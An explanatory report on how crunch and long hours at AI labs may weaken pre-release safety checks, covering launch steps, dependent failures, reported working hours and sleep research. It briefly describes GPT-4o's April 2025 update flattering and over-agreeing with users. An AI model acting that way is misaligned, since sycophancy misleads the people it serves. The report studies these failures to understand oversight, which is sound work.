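# Crunch periods and hardcore work culture at AI labs as a source of safety risk

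## What crunch is and which safety checks depend on people

Crunch is a period of sustained overtime, usually before a deadline or launch. The word comes from the video game industry, where weeks of 65 to 80 hours are common before a game's release. Staff at several leading AI developers now report weeks of that length or longer. These companies rely on staff to find dangerous behaviour in a model before its public release, so tired or hurried employees may put people outside the company at risk too.

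At the labs, a sprint is a short, intense push to finish a model, feature or product. Many software teams elsewhere use the word for any planning cycle of a week or two, with no overtime implied. A lab sprint should end within days or weeks, but several in a row without rest amount to crunch. The 996 schedule, which a number of Chinese technology companies adopted, runs from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, for a total of 72 hours. Hardcore culture is a norm more than a schedule. Very long hours are a condition of belonging, and they have no end date, whereas a crunch can stop when the product ships. The name comes from Elon Musk's phrase "extremely hardcore", which he used in a 2022 message to Twitter staff.

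### Fatigue, time pressure and workload

Discussions of overwork often conflate fatigue, time pressure and workload. Fatigue is a reduced ability to perform caused by lost sleep, long waking hours, the time of day or sustained work. Time pressure is having less time than it takes to do a task properly, whether or not the person is tired. Workload is the amount of work one person must handle in a given time.

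Time pressure, fatigue and heavy workload can occur separately. An evaluator who slept nine hours but has until noon to finish three days of tests is under time pressure but not fatigued. An engineer who wakes at 4 a.m. to look into a single alert, with nothing else to do until morning, has plenty of time but is tired and thinking poorly. A reviewer with forty code changes in the queue has a heavy workload, which becomes time pressure only if all forty are due tonight. The remedies also differ, since more sleep does nothing for the evaluator and a later deadline does little for the engineer if the alerts keep coming every night. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a paper on accidents in medicine and other hazardous work, likewise lists time pressure, understaffing and fatigue as separate conditions that provoke errors.

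Slack is spare time or staff that can absorb the unexpected, and it helps explain why some organisations cope with pressure much better than others. Air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers do complex, dangerous work under considerable time pressure with very few serious failures, which is evidence against the view that pressure alone makes work unsafe. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, describes how, when one air traffic controller has unusually many aircraft on the screen, colleagues and supervisors gather round without being asked, watch for danger points, and leave when the load eases. This requires colleagues with attention to spare, and in a company-wide crunch there may be none.

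### The steps of a launch

A check is any step meant to catch an error before it does harm. Labs arrange their checks differently and run several at once, but a model or update usually goes through roughly the following sequence.

The first step is **training changes**. Researchers alter the training data, the code, or the reward, which is the score that training pushes the model to raise. Someone has to notice when a change rewards the wrong thing, because any fault introduced here has to be found in later steps. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the behaviour to lapses in quality control while OpenAI was aligning the model.

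**Code review** means that someone other than the author reads a proposed software change before the team accepts it. The reviewer must notice what the change does, including what its author did not intend, and must be willing to reject it. If the reviewer misses something, or if nobody reviews the change, one person's mistake or bad idea goes straight into the product. In 2025, employees at Musk's company xAI twice avoided review when changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that its chatbot Grok receives before a conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that in February an employee told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and did so "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". In May, another change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI conceded in a statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, that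 someone had bypassed its review process for prompts.

A **safety evaluation** tests what a model can do, or tends to do, that could cause harm. Software runs much of it without getting tired, but people still choose the tests, check that they work and judge whether a strange score reflects the model or a broken test. A wrong result can lead them to approve a dangerous model. A missing test is harder to notice because nothing in the results points to it. According to OpenAI's own account, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no pre-release evaluation that tracked it.

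In **red-teaming**, people try to make the model misbehave to find its weaknesses. The work depends more on imagination and persistence than on following a procedure. A red-teamer who stops after ten failed attacks, when the fifteenth would have worked, will accurately report that the attacks failed but miss a weakness that someone else could find.

**Reading transcripts** catches problems that scores miss. Staff read records of the model's answers and actions, or talk to it themselves, and look for anything odd. OpenAI said in May 2025 that its experts spend significant time with each new model before launch, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Staff have to notice problems that no one has defined in advance, so what they are told to look for matters a good deal. OpenAI had asked the GPT-4o testers to attend to tone and style and had not mentioned sycophancy, but some still noticed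 that the model seemed slightly off.

Someone then makes the **decision to release**. That person must weigh conflicting results and be prepared to delay. With GPT-4o, the automated evaluations looked good, and so did the A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the new version. A few experts were uneasy, but OpenAI launched anyway. In a blog post that week, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) considered this the biggest miss, objecting that the company had trusted the numbers over the people. An error at this step makes earlier successes useless, as happened with the testers' correct observation.

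The last check is **on-call monitoring**, in which staff answer alerts about live systems, often at night or at weekends. They must recognise when a run of strange answers is a fault and decide whether to withdraw the update. A slow or mistaken response leaves the public exposed to the defect for longer. After the May incident, xAI promised a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems miss. In February, users of X had spotted the instruction in Grok's published prompt, and users also complained about the GPT-4o update before OpenAI withdrew it.

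These cases show how much still depends on a person noticing a problem, or on being heard after noticing it, but they are not evidence that anyone at OpenAI or xAI was tired or rushed. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, attributed the February change to an employee who had not yet absorbed the company's culture.

### Active failures, latent failures and layers of defence

In a 1990 paper, James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, distinguished two ways people contribute to disasters. Active failures are errors and violations with an immediate bad effect, typically committed by someone at the controls, such as a pilot, train driver or control-room operator. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damage lies dormant, sometimes for years, until it combines with a local trigger. They come mostly from designers, managers and maintenance staff. At an AI lab, an engineer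 who pushes a faulty prompt to the live system commits an active failure. Leaving out an evaluation is a latent failure, as is setting a launch date that leaves four days for three weeks of testing.

Reason thought latent failures were the larger danger. He cited an analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, which found 387 root causes. People were behind at least 92% of them, but plant operators had initiated only about 8%; most of the rest came from maintenance or management decisions. Those percentages shouldn't be applied to AI labs, but the distinction between operator errors and latent failures still matters for crunch because the effects can outlast the tiredness. If a team drops a test during a sprint, it stays dropped until somebody remembers it, even if the engineers have recovered after a week's sleep.

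He also explained why sensible managers make such decisions. Money and time spent on production bring fairly certain results and quick, pleasant feedback, whereas safety spending brings uncertain results and feedback that is intermittent, mostly negative and perhaps compelling only after an accident. One of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open. The crew was overworked and short-handed, and management was pressing hard to keep the ship on its docking schedule at Dover. The inquiry did not regard the crew as the main instigators of the accident.

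Hazardous industries protect themselves with several layers of defence. In 2000, James Reason compared these layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer stops most hazards but has holes that open, close and move. A hole in one layer usually does no harm because the next layer stops the hazard, and an accident happens only when the holes in many layers line up. The steps of a model launch are layers of this kind. A fault missed in a sloppy code review may do no harm if the safety evaluation finds it.

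### When the layers fail together

The Swiss cheese model is reassuring only if the holes are largely independent. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) sets out the usual understanding, in which the holes open and close at random and harm follows when they all happen to align. Crunch breaks that assumption because the code reviewer, the evaluator, the red-teamer, the executive who signs off and the engineer on call are all working towards one launch date, so a single decision about that date can weaken all their checks in the same week. Reason's theory allows for this, since he held that one latent condition can both provoke errors and weaken defences, but the drawing of the model makes this easy to forget.

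If two checks each miss 10% of faults and fail independently, 1% of faults get past both. Now suppose that the same number of faults occur each week, but one week in five is a crunch week, and each check misses 30% of faults in a crunch week and 5% otherwise. (These rates are invented.) Averaged over the year, each check still misses 10%. In a calm week, the pair misses 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. In a crunch week, it misses 30% of 30%, or 9%, which is 36 times as much. The pair's average over the year is 2%, twice the rate for independent checks.

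In general, if the two checks share a miss rate *q* that varies from week to week, the fraction of faults that passes both is

average of *q*² = (average of *q*)² + variance of *q*.

The variance is the amount the common cause adds to the chance that both checks miss a fault. Anyone who audits each check separately over a whole year will find the expected 10% miss rate and see nothing wrong. The common cause also makes additional checks less useful. If three such checks were independent, all three would miss 0.1% of faults, but in this example they miss 0.55%, so the gap widens to more than fivefold. Crunch may also cause people to write more faults, which would multiply the number that escape.

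Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assesses a deficiency at a plant, it raises its estimates of the probability that the affected component will fail and the probability of a common-cause failure, because the same deficiency could have affected every backup. It has found that this adjustment is often a substantial part of the total risk.

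For human tasks one of the most widely used methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants. It includes formulas for the case in which one failure makes the next more likely. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, rewrite them as a single expression: if a check alone would miss a share *k* of faults, then after an earlier failure it misses *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, where *a* is the degree of dependence. THERP sets *a* at 5% for low dependence, one seventh for moderate and one half for high. For two checks that each miss 10%:

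| Dependence | Second check misses, once the first has missed | Faults that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 10% |

These values of *a* are conventions. Yang and Park note that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park's estimates, from student operators starting up a simulated reactor, range from about 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on one or two double failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the pairs are successive actions by an operator, not a piece of work and its review. The direction of the effect is therefore credible, but its size is unknown.

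Checks in a busy lab are not necessarily strongly linked, though. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, written at Idaho National Laboratory for users of a later nuclear method, Whaley and Kelly (2012) argue that whole tasks are usually independent and that an analyst should need a compelling reason to treat them as dependent. They also warn against double counting. Short time and high stress can affect several tasks at once, but an analyst who has already raised each task's error rate to allow for them should not correct again for the same pressure. The crunch-week calculation above, with its 30%, is an example of this.

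The extra correction in the table mainly accounts for a shared mistaken belief. Whaley and Kelly note that an organisation's culture can spread such a belief across different crews and long periods. A second checker is also less independent when the checker and the person being checked know and trust each other and the checker works without a form. New information can reduce this dependence if people take it seriously, and so can a new person, a shift change or even a toilet break. If everyone at a lab has spent a month of evenings together, convinced that the model is ready, they could plausibly miss more errors and also share a blind spot. An outside tester is less likely to share that blind spot, but still faces the deadline if the lab hands over the model two days before launch.

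### From long hours to harm

The claim that crunch makes AI releases less safe depends on three causal steps: long hours or short deadlines lead to worse or missing checks; as a result, more escaped defects (errors that pass every check) reach users or live systems; and some of those defects do harm. Each step needs its own evidence, however strong the evidence for the others.

The best evidence on whether long hours or tight deadlines weaken checks would compare the same people doing the same checks when rested and when tired, or with enough time and with too little. A survey showing that staff work 80 hours does not establish this effect. Testing whether weaker checks let more defects through requires counting the defects that got through relative to how much new work the team produced, because a launch period brings more changes, and therefore more defects, even if the checking is as good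 as ever. It also matters whether a later layer of checks caught what an earlier one missed.

The link from defects to harm is the weakest. James Reason argued in 1990 that very few unsafe acts end in injury or damage, because defences are layered. Most bugs are only a nuisance. A flaw in a test for dangerous capabilities could matter enormously or not at all, depending on what the model can do and who is using it.

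The cause of an incident also can't be inferred from the incident alone. OpenAI's missing sycophancy test could have resulted from a short deadline, too few evaluators, or a rested, unhurried team that misjudged what mattered, and more sleep would not have helped in any of these cases.

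## Reported working hours and launch sprints at AI labs

Most public evidence about working hours at AI labs consists of what staff have told journalists or posted online. There is a fair amount about xAI and OpenAI, less about Anthropic, Google and Meta, and very little about Chinese developers. It is good evidence that some people who build models and products work extremely long hours before a launch. It is much weaker evidence of how many people do this and for how much of the year, and it includes hardly anything about the staff who run safety evaluations.

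### xAI

In November 2022, Musk told Twitter's remaining staff to commit to an "extremely hardcore" culture or leave with severance pay (Nolan, 2025, *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China's outlawed '996' work model*). At 1:30 a.m. on 3 November 2023, he texted xAI's group chat that the team would need to go "extremely hardcore" for 36 hours.

Toby Pohlen, a founding member of xAI, told this story on X in 2026, after leaving the company, and Business Insider covered it in *xAI founding member describes 'grind' to get first Grok model out*. Pohlen wrote that when the text arrived, xAI had a partly fine-tuned model and a half-finished user interface. The team split up the tasks, and by the following evening the company had announced Grok. His account fits the dates in *Timeline of xAI*. Musk announced on 3 November that xAI would release its first product to a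 limited group, and it launched the next day.

Pohlen proudly remembers "a day and a half of straight coding and shipping". The passages that Business Insider quotes do not mention testing for harmful behaviour. Someone may have tested for it earlier or at the same time, and a release to a limited group would have contained some of the damage from a serious fault.

In late 2025 an xAI employee, Parsa Tajik, wrote on X that he had worked for 36 hours without sleep, had nearly "died" and felt "super-energized". Notebookcheck's *xAI employee works 36 hours without sleep* also covers the replies. Ayush Jaiswal, whom Notebookcheck describes as a colleague, answered that work-life balance is a great concept, which they recommend to their competitors. Musk, xAI's owner, added a laughing emoji. The replies are arguably better evidence than the number of hours, which Tajik may have exaggerated. Every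 other employee could see how Musk regarded a night without sleep, and a hardcore culture depends on signals of that kind.

The other post came from Giri Kuncoro, an engineer who joined xAI on 13 January 2026 to work on the live systems that users depend on. Kuncoro was still at the office at 9 p.m. on the first day. At 5:30 a.m. one day in March, Kuncoro posted about closing the laptop after 19 hours of work, "my longest" day at xAI so far, and about never having felt more alive. *Engineer Describes 19-Hour Workday at Elon Musk's xAI in Viral Post* (Bhattacharya, 2026) quotes Kuncoro's messages about both days. The March post gives the length of Kuncoro's longest day in the first two months, but not of a usual day.

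The best source on an ordinary month at xAI is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, 2026), a Washington Post investigation based on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of them anonymous. After Musk turned his attention back to xAI in spring 2025, work regularly ran into nights and weekends, and some employees were advised not to take holidays in late spring or early summer. Two people said that Musk was constantly at the offices and sometimes slept there. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's request for comment. The investigation is mainly about sexual material produced with Grok, so it covers hours in a few sentences and gives no weekly total. Still, its sources were not advertising how hard they had worked, so their accounts are a useful addition to the posts on X.

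### OpenAI

The fullest description of a sprint by a named person comes from Calvin French-Owen, who published his reflections on working at OpenAI on 15 July 2025. He was an engineer there from May 2024 to June 2025, according to *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025). Gizmodo's *An Engineer's Diary Reveals the Human Cost of Building OpenAI's Next Big Thing* focuses on the part of his reflections about Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing and editing software.

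A small team took Codex from the first line of code to a public launch in seven weeks. French-Owen was up until 11 or midnight most nights, woke at 5:30 with a newborn, and went back to the office at 7. He also worked most weekends. He had earlier co-founded the data company Segment, and he said the sprint was probably the hardest he had worked in nearly a decade.

He gave no weekly total in that passage. If he worked from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. with two hours off for meals and travel, five weekdays come to 70 hours, and a ten-hour Saturday brings the week to roughly 80. The true figure is lower if he spent some of those evenings with his family. Going to bed at 11 or midnight and waking at 5:30 left him at most five and a half to six and a half hours of sleep a night, though his baby was part of the reason.

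The night before the launch, French-Owen and four colleagues stayed up until 4 a.m. deploying the "monolith", the large program that contained the main application, and were back at 8 for the announcement and livestream. If he had got up at his usual time of 5:30 a.m., he had been awake for 22 and a half hours when they finished. This is the most concrete report of tired people at a lab doing work where a mistake could reach users directly. Codex still launched on schedule, and French-Owen calls his time at OpenAI the "ride of a lifetime".

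French-Owen's working hours are good evidence only about one team in one spring. OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people while he was there (Willison, 2025, *Reflections on OpenAI*), and after about a year he had been at the company longer than roughly 70% of its staff. That growth should in principle have eased the workload, but newcomers can't immediately take over from an exhausted team that knows the system.

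In August 2026, the BBC spoke to current and former workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder* (2026) summarises the interviews. One former technical employee of OpenAI reported working at least 70 hours in most weeks before leaving in 2025, and going in on a Saturday or Sunday to catch up or check that nothing had broken. The same person described regular "crisis meetings" and harsh performance reviews that could end in sudden layoffs.

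This person now works 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI start-up, except during its release sprints. The comparison is more useful than the 70-hour figure alone because someone who counts lunch or late-night messages as work probably does so in both jobs. The gap of 10 to 20 hours is therefore likely to be real even if both totals are too high.

Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also told the BBC that major development pushes can last for weeks and require more than 90 hours of work a week. Neither company responded to the BBC. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had encouraged other companies to experiment with a four-day week on full pay. The former employee said that OpenAI had not tried one while they worked there.

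A short launch schedule alone is a poor guide to how many hours people worked. Every's *OpenAI Gave Us a Glimpse Into Their AI Coding Playbook* (2025) describes how four OpenAI engineers used Codex to build the Android version of the company's Sora app in 28 days. Partway through, one of them, RJ Marsan, shattered his wrist in a bike race and kept working by dictating to Codex. He had time to race, so he probably wasn't working 100-hour weeks.

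### Anthropic, Google and Meta

The most widely repeated figure for working hours at AI labs, 80 to 100 a week, comes from *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report from October 2025. The report opens with Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic who no longer has time for social media. According to the report, top researchers and executives at the biggest labs regularly work those hours, and staff at Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Apple and OpenAI see their work as critical to a historic moment.

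The reporters give the figure of 80 to 100 hours in their own words and don't say how many people they asked. None of the people they quote by name gives a number. Batson compares the intensity with that of his work in a testing lab during the Covid-19 pandemic. Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says everyone is working all the time and nobody takes a holiday. Aparna Chennapragada, a product executive at Microsoft, describes a "second shift" that nobody has imposed on her.

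Olson and Bobrowsky say a relatively small group of people work like this. Many of them are improving core models or building new capabilities into products, and they often keep working after lower-paid colleagues have gone home. Sewak's "everyone" presumably means the people around her. Many interviewees said the pace had worn them down, but they also said repeatedly that they worked long hours by choice.

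Some staff at Meta had less choice. A current and a former employee told the BBC that workers described being moved onto AI teams as being "drafted", according to TechSpot. The former employee said that anyone who refused would have to quit. Workers described late nights, weekend work and feeling on call even when they were not working. Some of these teams were building infrastructure to measure how well models do jobs that people normally do, and the former employee saw no clear endpoint to the work. Meta has reportedly since softened its approach to reassignment. A spokesperson declined to comment.

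Meta also had fewer people to share the work after it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, though it cut none from TBD Lab, the new group that develops its main models. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* quotes a memo in which Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer, told staff that decisions would need fewer conversations and that each person would be "more load-bearing". Wang meant this as an advantage, and fewer conversations may well speed things up, but a team that depends on every member has little spare capacity.

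The evidence on Google is thinner. In February 2025, its co-founder Sergey Brin recommended that staff working on Gemini put in 60 hours a week, and Sewak's remarks suggest that some people at DeepMind work even longer. The one detailed complaint comes from outside the AI teams. Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026, told the BBC that the company had moved processors and memory storage to AI projects, and that other internal engineering systems then failed more often. He said engineers frequently had to work through the night to deal with the problems. Google declined to comment. If Shali is right about the cause, the AI race can lead to overnight work even for engineers who don't work on AI.

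### Start-ups and the 996 schedule

Smaller companies have put their expected hours in writing. Rilla, an AI start-up, tells people in its job listings not to apply unless they are excited about working roughly 70 hours a week in person. Its head of growth told Wired that nearly all of its roughly 80 staff follow a 996 schedule, Nolan reports. Another start-up, Sonatic, advertised a seven-day-a-week, on-site job with free housing, according to Axios' *Overwork is so back*. People familiar with the matter told Olson and Bobrowsky that some start-ups write workweeks of more than 80 hours into their employment contracts.

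In *The Pulse #142*, a newsletter for software engineers, Orosz (2025) likewise says that weeks of 80 hours or more are becoming the norm across AI start-ups. He also mentions buyouts for employees of the AI coding company Windsurf who were not "hardcore" enough. Musk had given Twitter's staff a similar choice three years earlier.

Job listings are in one way better evidence than interviews, because the employer wrote them and can't easily disown them. But they show the hours a company wants, which may differ from the hours its staff work. None of these start-ups is among the leading developers whose models raise the most serious safety concerns.

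A backlash against the 996 schedule began in China around 2019. In 2021, after several deaths that people had linked to the 12-hour days, China's Supreme People's Court and Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security jointly declared the schedule illegal. People in Silicon Valley now justify long hours partly as a way to keep up with China, particularly since DeepSeek released a model that rivalled some of the best American ones. The history of 996 shows that long hours were common in the industry from which Chinese AI labs recruit, and that the schedule is now illegal, but it doesn't show how long engineers at DeepSeek or other Chinese labs work today.

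### Saturday meals in San Francisco

Ramp's *Our data shows San Francisco tech workers are working Saturdays* (2025) provides the only evidence that does not depend on people's memory or candour. Ara Kharazian, an economist, used the payment company's corporate card transactions to look for a sixth working day. He calculated what share of employees' restaurant, delivery and takeout transactions at businesses based in San Francisco fell in each hour of the week. The share from about noon to midnight on Saturday was markedly higher in January to August 2025 than in the same months of 2024.

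Earlier years had no such bump. New York's was about a quarter of the size and came mostly after 8 p.m., which looks more like late dinners than a full working day. These comparisons make it unlikely that the San Francisco result is a seasonal effect or a general change in how companies use their cards.

Kharazian concluded that 996 is real, but his data show only that companies paid for more meals on Saturdays. That number could rise without anyone working longer hours, because employees who already worked Saturdays at home might move to an office with free food, or firms might start paying for weekend meals.

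Kharazian's use of shares corrects for the growth of Ramp's business, but it also makes the weekday results hard to interpret, because a larger Saturday share lowers the share left for other days. If an office buys 100 weekday meals and 5 Saturday meals in a typical week, and 100 and 10 a year later, the weekday share falls from 95.2% to 90.9% although the number of weekday meals has not changed. The small and often negative weekday differences he found therefore do not mean that weekdays got shorter. However, a big shift towards finishing at 9 p.m. should have increased dinners relative to lunches, and he reports no such increase. The data give some support for the six-day week in 996 but almost none for the 9 p.m. finish.

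On KQED's radio programme *Hustle Culture is Back in Silicon Valley*, Kharazian estimated that 40,000 to 60,000 more people in San Francisco were working weekends. He also described a surge on both Saturdays and Sundays, but his written analysis found one only on Saturdays. The estimate is rough, particularly because Ramp's customers tend to be firms that adopt technology quickly.

The data are even less informative about AI labs. The Saturday increase appears across many sectors, and Ramp does not break out individual companies. Meta's AI researchers work in Menlo Park, outside San Francisco. Some AI companies serve food at the office on weekends, so their staff might order little from restaurants. The spending data lend the interviews some support by making it more believable that weekend work in San Francisco grew in 2025, but they can't confirm a figure such as 80 or 100 hours.

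### How far to trust the hours

The accounts from the leading labs are grouped below by whether they cover one night, one sprint or an ordinary week, because the same number of hours implies very different things in each case.

| Lab | Who gave the account | What they reported | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Pohlen, named, after leaving | 36 hours of coding and shipping | One launch, November 2023 | Business Insider |
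| xAI | Tajik, named | 36 hours without sleep | One episode, late 2025 | Notebookcheck |
| xAI | Kuncoro, named | 19 hours | Longest day since joining, March 2026 | Bhattacharya |
| xAI | Former employees, some anonymous | Regular nights and weekends, no total | From spring 2025 | Siddiqui and colleagues |
| OpenAI | French-Owen, named, after leaving | Up to 11 or midnight most nights, most weekends | One seven-week sprint, 2025 | Gizmodo |
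| OpenAI | Former employee, anonymous | At least 70 hours a week | Most weeks before leaving in 2025 | TechSpot |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Employees, anonymous | Over 90 hours a week | Pushes that can last for weeks | TechSpot |
| Several labs | Reporters' summary | 80 to 100 hours a week | Regular weeks of a small group, 2025 | Olson and Bobrowsky |

Only the last row and the former OpenAI employee give a figure for working hours in an ordinary week, and together they cover one person and a group of unknown size.

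The reported hours are also likely to be too high, because people who estimate a long working week from memory tend to overstate it. These weeks are hard to measure too. A researcher may spend an evening occasionally checking a training run, and the Meta workers who felt on call at all times could honestly count all of their on-call hours as work or none of them.

Another reason for caution about the highest reported hours is that an exaggeration of 20 hours, which would hardly change the impression a news story makes, could make someone with time for a full night's sleep appear seriously short of it. Someone who works 100 of the week's 168 hours and sleeps eight hours a night has 12 left, or about an hour and 40 minutes a day for eating, washing, travelling and everything else. Someone who works 80 hours has 32 left, or about four and a half hours a day. An 80-hour week is miserable for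 most people but compatible with a full night's sleep, while a 100-hour week almost forces a person to sleep less.

Public accounts probably overrepresent long hours, because an engineer who worked 45 hours has little reason to post about it. Lora Kelley, a journalist who covered the trend for the New York Times, told KQED that some of the talk is posturing. After several years of layoffs, technology workers want to show that they deserve their pay, and founders want to show investors and potential hires how committed they are. This concern applies most strongly to the xAI posts, because Musk could read them and reward the people who wrote them.

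Repeated coverage has made the evidence look more extensive than it is. PYMNTS reported that working for America's AI giants means working 80 to 100 hours a week, but its source, a Wall Street Journal report, had said this only of a small subset. Axios kept that qualification but relied on the same report and on Ramp's data, which Olson and Bobrowsky had also used, so the three articles contain two pieces of evidence between them.

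Even so, the accounts should not be dismissed as boasting. French-Owen and Pohlen liked their jobs, and the former OpenAI employee who talked to the BBC apparently did not, yet they describe similar nights and weekends, a pattern that people with opposite reasons for talking are unlikely to have invented. The companies have not offered a competing figure, and no lab publishes its staff's working hours, though most could presumably estimate them from door badges and the times at which engineers submit code.

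It seems that a minority of staff at the leading labs often work 60 to 80 hours a week, and much longer for some launches. The 60-hour figure is a guess that allows for exaggeration. The size of the minority is unknown.

### Do safety staff work these hours?

The reports are mostly about people who build models and products. Their fatigue could affect safety even if the evaluators are rested. Kuncoro's 19 hours and French-Owen's 4 a.m. deployment both involved systems that users would rely on directly.

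Little has been reported about safety staff themselves. Batson comes closest to a named safety researcher on an intense schedule. He told Olson and Bobrowsky that Anthropic's stated concern for ethical, human-aligned AI drives his work, and that he and his colleagues are trying to understand models faster than the models change. AI workers also described "captains", whom companies appoint for short rotations to watch model outputs closely. Short rotations suit tiring work because somebody fresh takes over before the last person's attention fades. Other captains oversee a product's development for several weeks at a time, without that relief.

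The best-known complaint from a safety team is that OpenAI allowed too little time to test GPT-4o. In 2024 members of the team felt pressed to finish testing in a week to meet a May launch date, according to a Washington Post report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni in just one week*. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that an OpenAI spokesman conceded the launch had been stressful for the team but denied that the company had cut corners. Neither the complaint nor the reply shows whether the testers worked through the night or ran fewer tests.

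xAI's safety staff may have been the most exposed to crunch, since for most of 2025 the team had just two or three members, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. Their investigation does not report how many hours those two or three people worked.

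## How lost sleep and long shifts cause errors

Long working hours can weaken safety checks by cutting into sleep, and researchers have measured this effect far more thoroughly than any other effect of crunch. The evidence comes from volunteers in sleep laboratories, student programmers, hospital doctors and a refinery explosion. Nobody seems to have made comparable measurements of staff at an AI lab.

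### Sleep pressure and the body clock

Sleep researchers usually explain sleepiness with the two-process model, which Alexander Borbély published in 1982. One process is sleep pressure, which builds up while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The other is the body clock, which promotes wakefulness or sleep according to the time of day, however long the person has been awake.

Borbély (2022) recalls in *The two‐process model of sleep regulation* that in 1980 his team kept volunteers awake for 40.5 hours and then recorded their brain activity as they slept. The longer people had been awake, the stronger the slow brain waves of deep sleep were at the start, but the waves faded at the same exponential rate after sleep deprivation as after a normal day. Researchers have used these waves to measure sleep pressure ever since.

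While a person is awake, sleep pressure *S* climbs towards a ceiling of 1, more and more slowly as it gets closer:

*S* after *t* hours awake = 1 − (1 − *S*₀) × e^(−*t*/18.2)

Here *S*₀ is the pressure on waking. The time constant of 18.2 hours is the time it takes the gap between the pressure and its ceiling to shrink to about 37% of its starting size. During sleep, pressure falls towards zero with a time constant of 4.2 hours. *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation* (Skeldon and Dijk, 2025) uses these values, with people waking at an average pressure of 0.17 and falling asleep at an average of 0.67.

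After a normal day of 16 hours, the pressure is 1 − 0.83 × 0.415, or 0.66, almost exactly the bedtime level. After 36 hours, the length of the longest stints xAI staff have described, it is 1 − 0.83 × 0.138, or 0.89. The first 16 hours add 0.49 and the next 20 add only 0.23. *S* measures the need for sleep, not the number of mistakes, so this smaller increase doesn't imply that the last 20 hours do less harm.

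These figures are less certain than their decimal places suggest. *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment* (Yin, Julius and Wen, 2021) traces both time constants to a study of eight healthy people, though it adds that a later study found similar values. Borbély acknowledges that he had no data for the rising curve when he first drew it.

How sleepy people are depends on the time of day as well as how long they have been awake. The body clock's push for wakefulness is strongest in the early evening and weakest in the early morning, according to Van Dongen and Dinges (2005). Skeldon and Dijk put the low point at about 6 a.m. in young adults. Yin and colleagues combine the body clock with sleep pressure, which builds with time awake. They raise sleep pressure by up to about 0.13 when the clock's push is weakest and lower it by the same amount when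 the push is strongest.

French-Owen's 4 a.m. deployment of Codex at OpenAI may have come 22 and a half hours after he woke. If so, his sleep pressure would have been about 0.76, and his body clock would have raised his sleepiness to 0.87. Somebody who got up at 7 a.m. and worked for 36 hours would finish at 7 p.m. the next day with a sleep pressure of 0.89, but their body clock would lower their sleepiness to 0.76. On this rough estimate, the 4 a.m. deployment is the worse moment, even though the other person has been awake more than 13 hours longer. People who feel a second wind on the evening after an all-nighter are probably feeling the effect of their body clock, while their need for sleep is still growing.

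Excitement can also hide the need for sleep. The originators of the model thought that coffee, light and motivation could raise the threshold at which a person falls asleep. Skeldon and Dijk describe this as "wake effort", an extra drive that keeps someone awake after they would normally have fallen asleep. It leaves the pressure to sleep unchanged. An engineer who feels "super-energized" after 36 hours, as one at xAI reported, may still be in poor condition to review code.

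### Two weeks of short nights

A long crunch consists mostly of short nights, perhaps with an all-nighter at the end. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* distinguishes sleep restriction, which is shortened sleep on several nights in a row, from sleep deprivation, which is no sleep at all for at least one night.

The equation is a poor guide to the effects of repeated short nights. Suppose someone who normally wakes at a pressure of 0.17 starts sleeping four hours a night. The pressure on waking rises to 0.28 after the first short night and 0.29 after the second, then hardly changes, because higher pressure also falls faster during sleep. *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction* likewise reports little evidence from sleep measurements that pressure accumulates from one short night to the next. If errors depended only on sleep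 pressure, people would make about as many on the third day of a crunch as on the thirtieth.

Performance does not level off like that. In an experiment published in 2003, Hans Van Dongen and his colleagues randomly assigned healthy adults aged 21 to 38 to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for 14 nights. Another group went three nights without sleep. All 48 participants lived in a laboratory, where they were constantly observed and could not nap. People who had four or six hours in bed got worse on every cognitive task over time, and the four-hour group got worse faster. By the end, their deficits were as large as those of people who had gone up to two nights without sleep.

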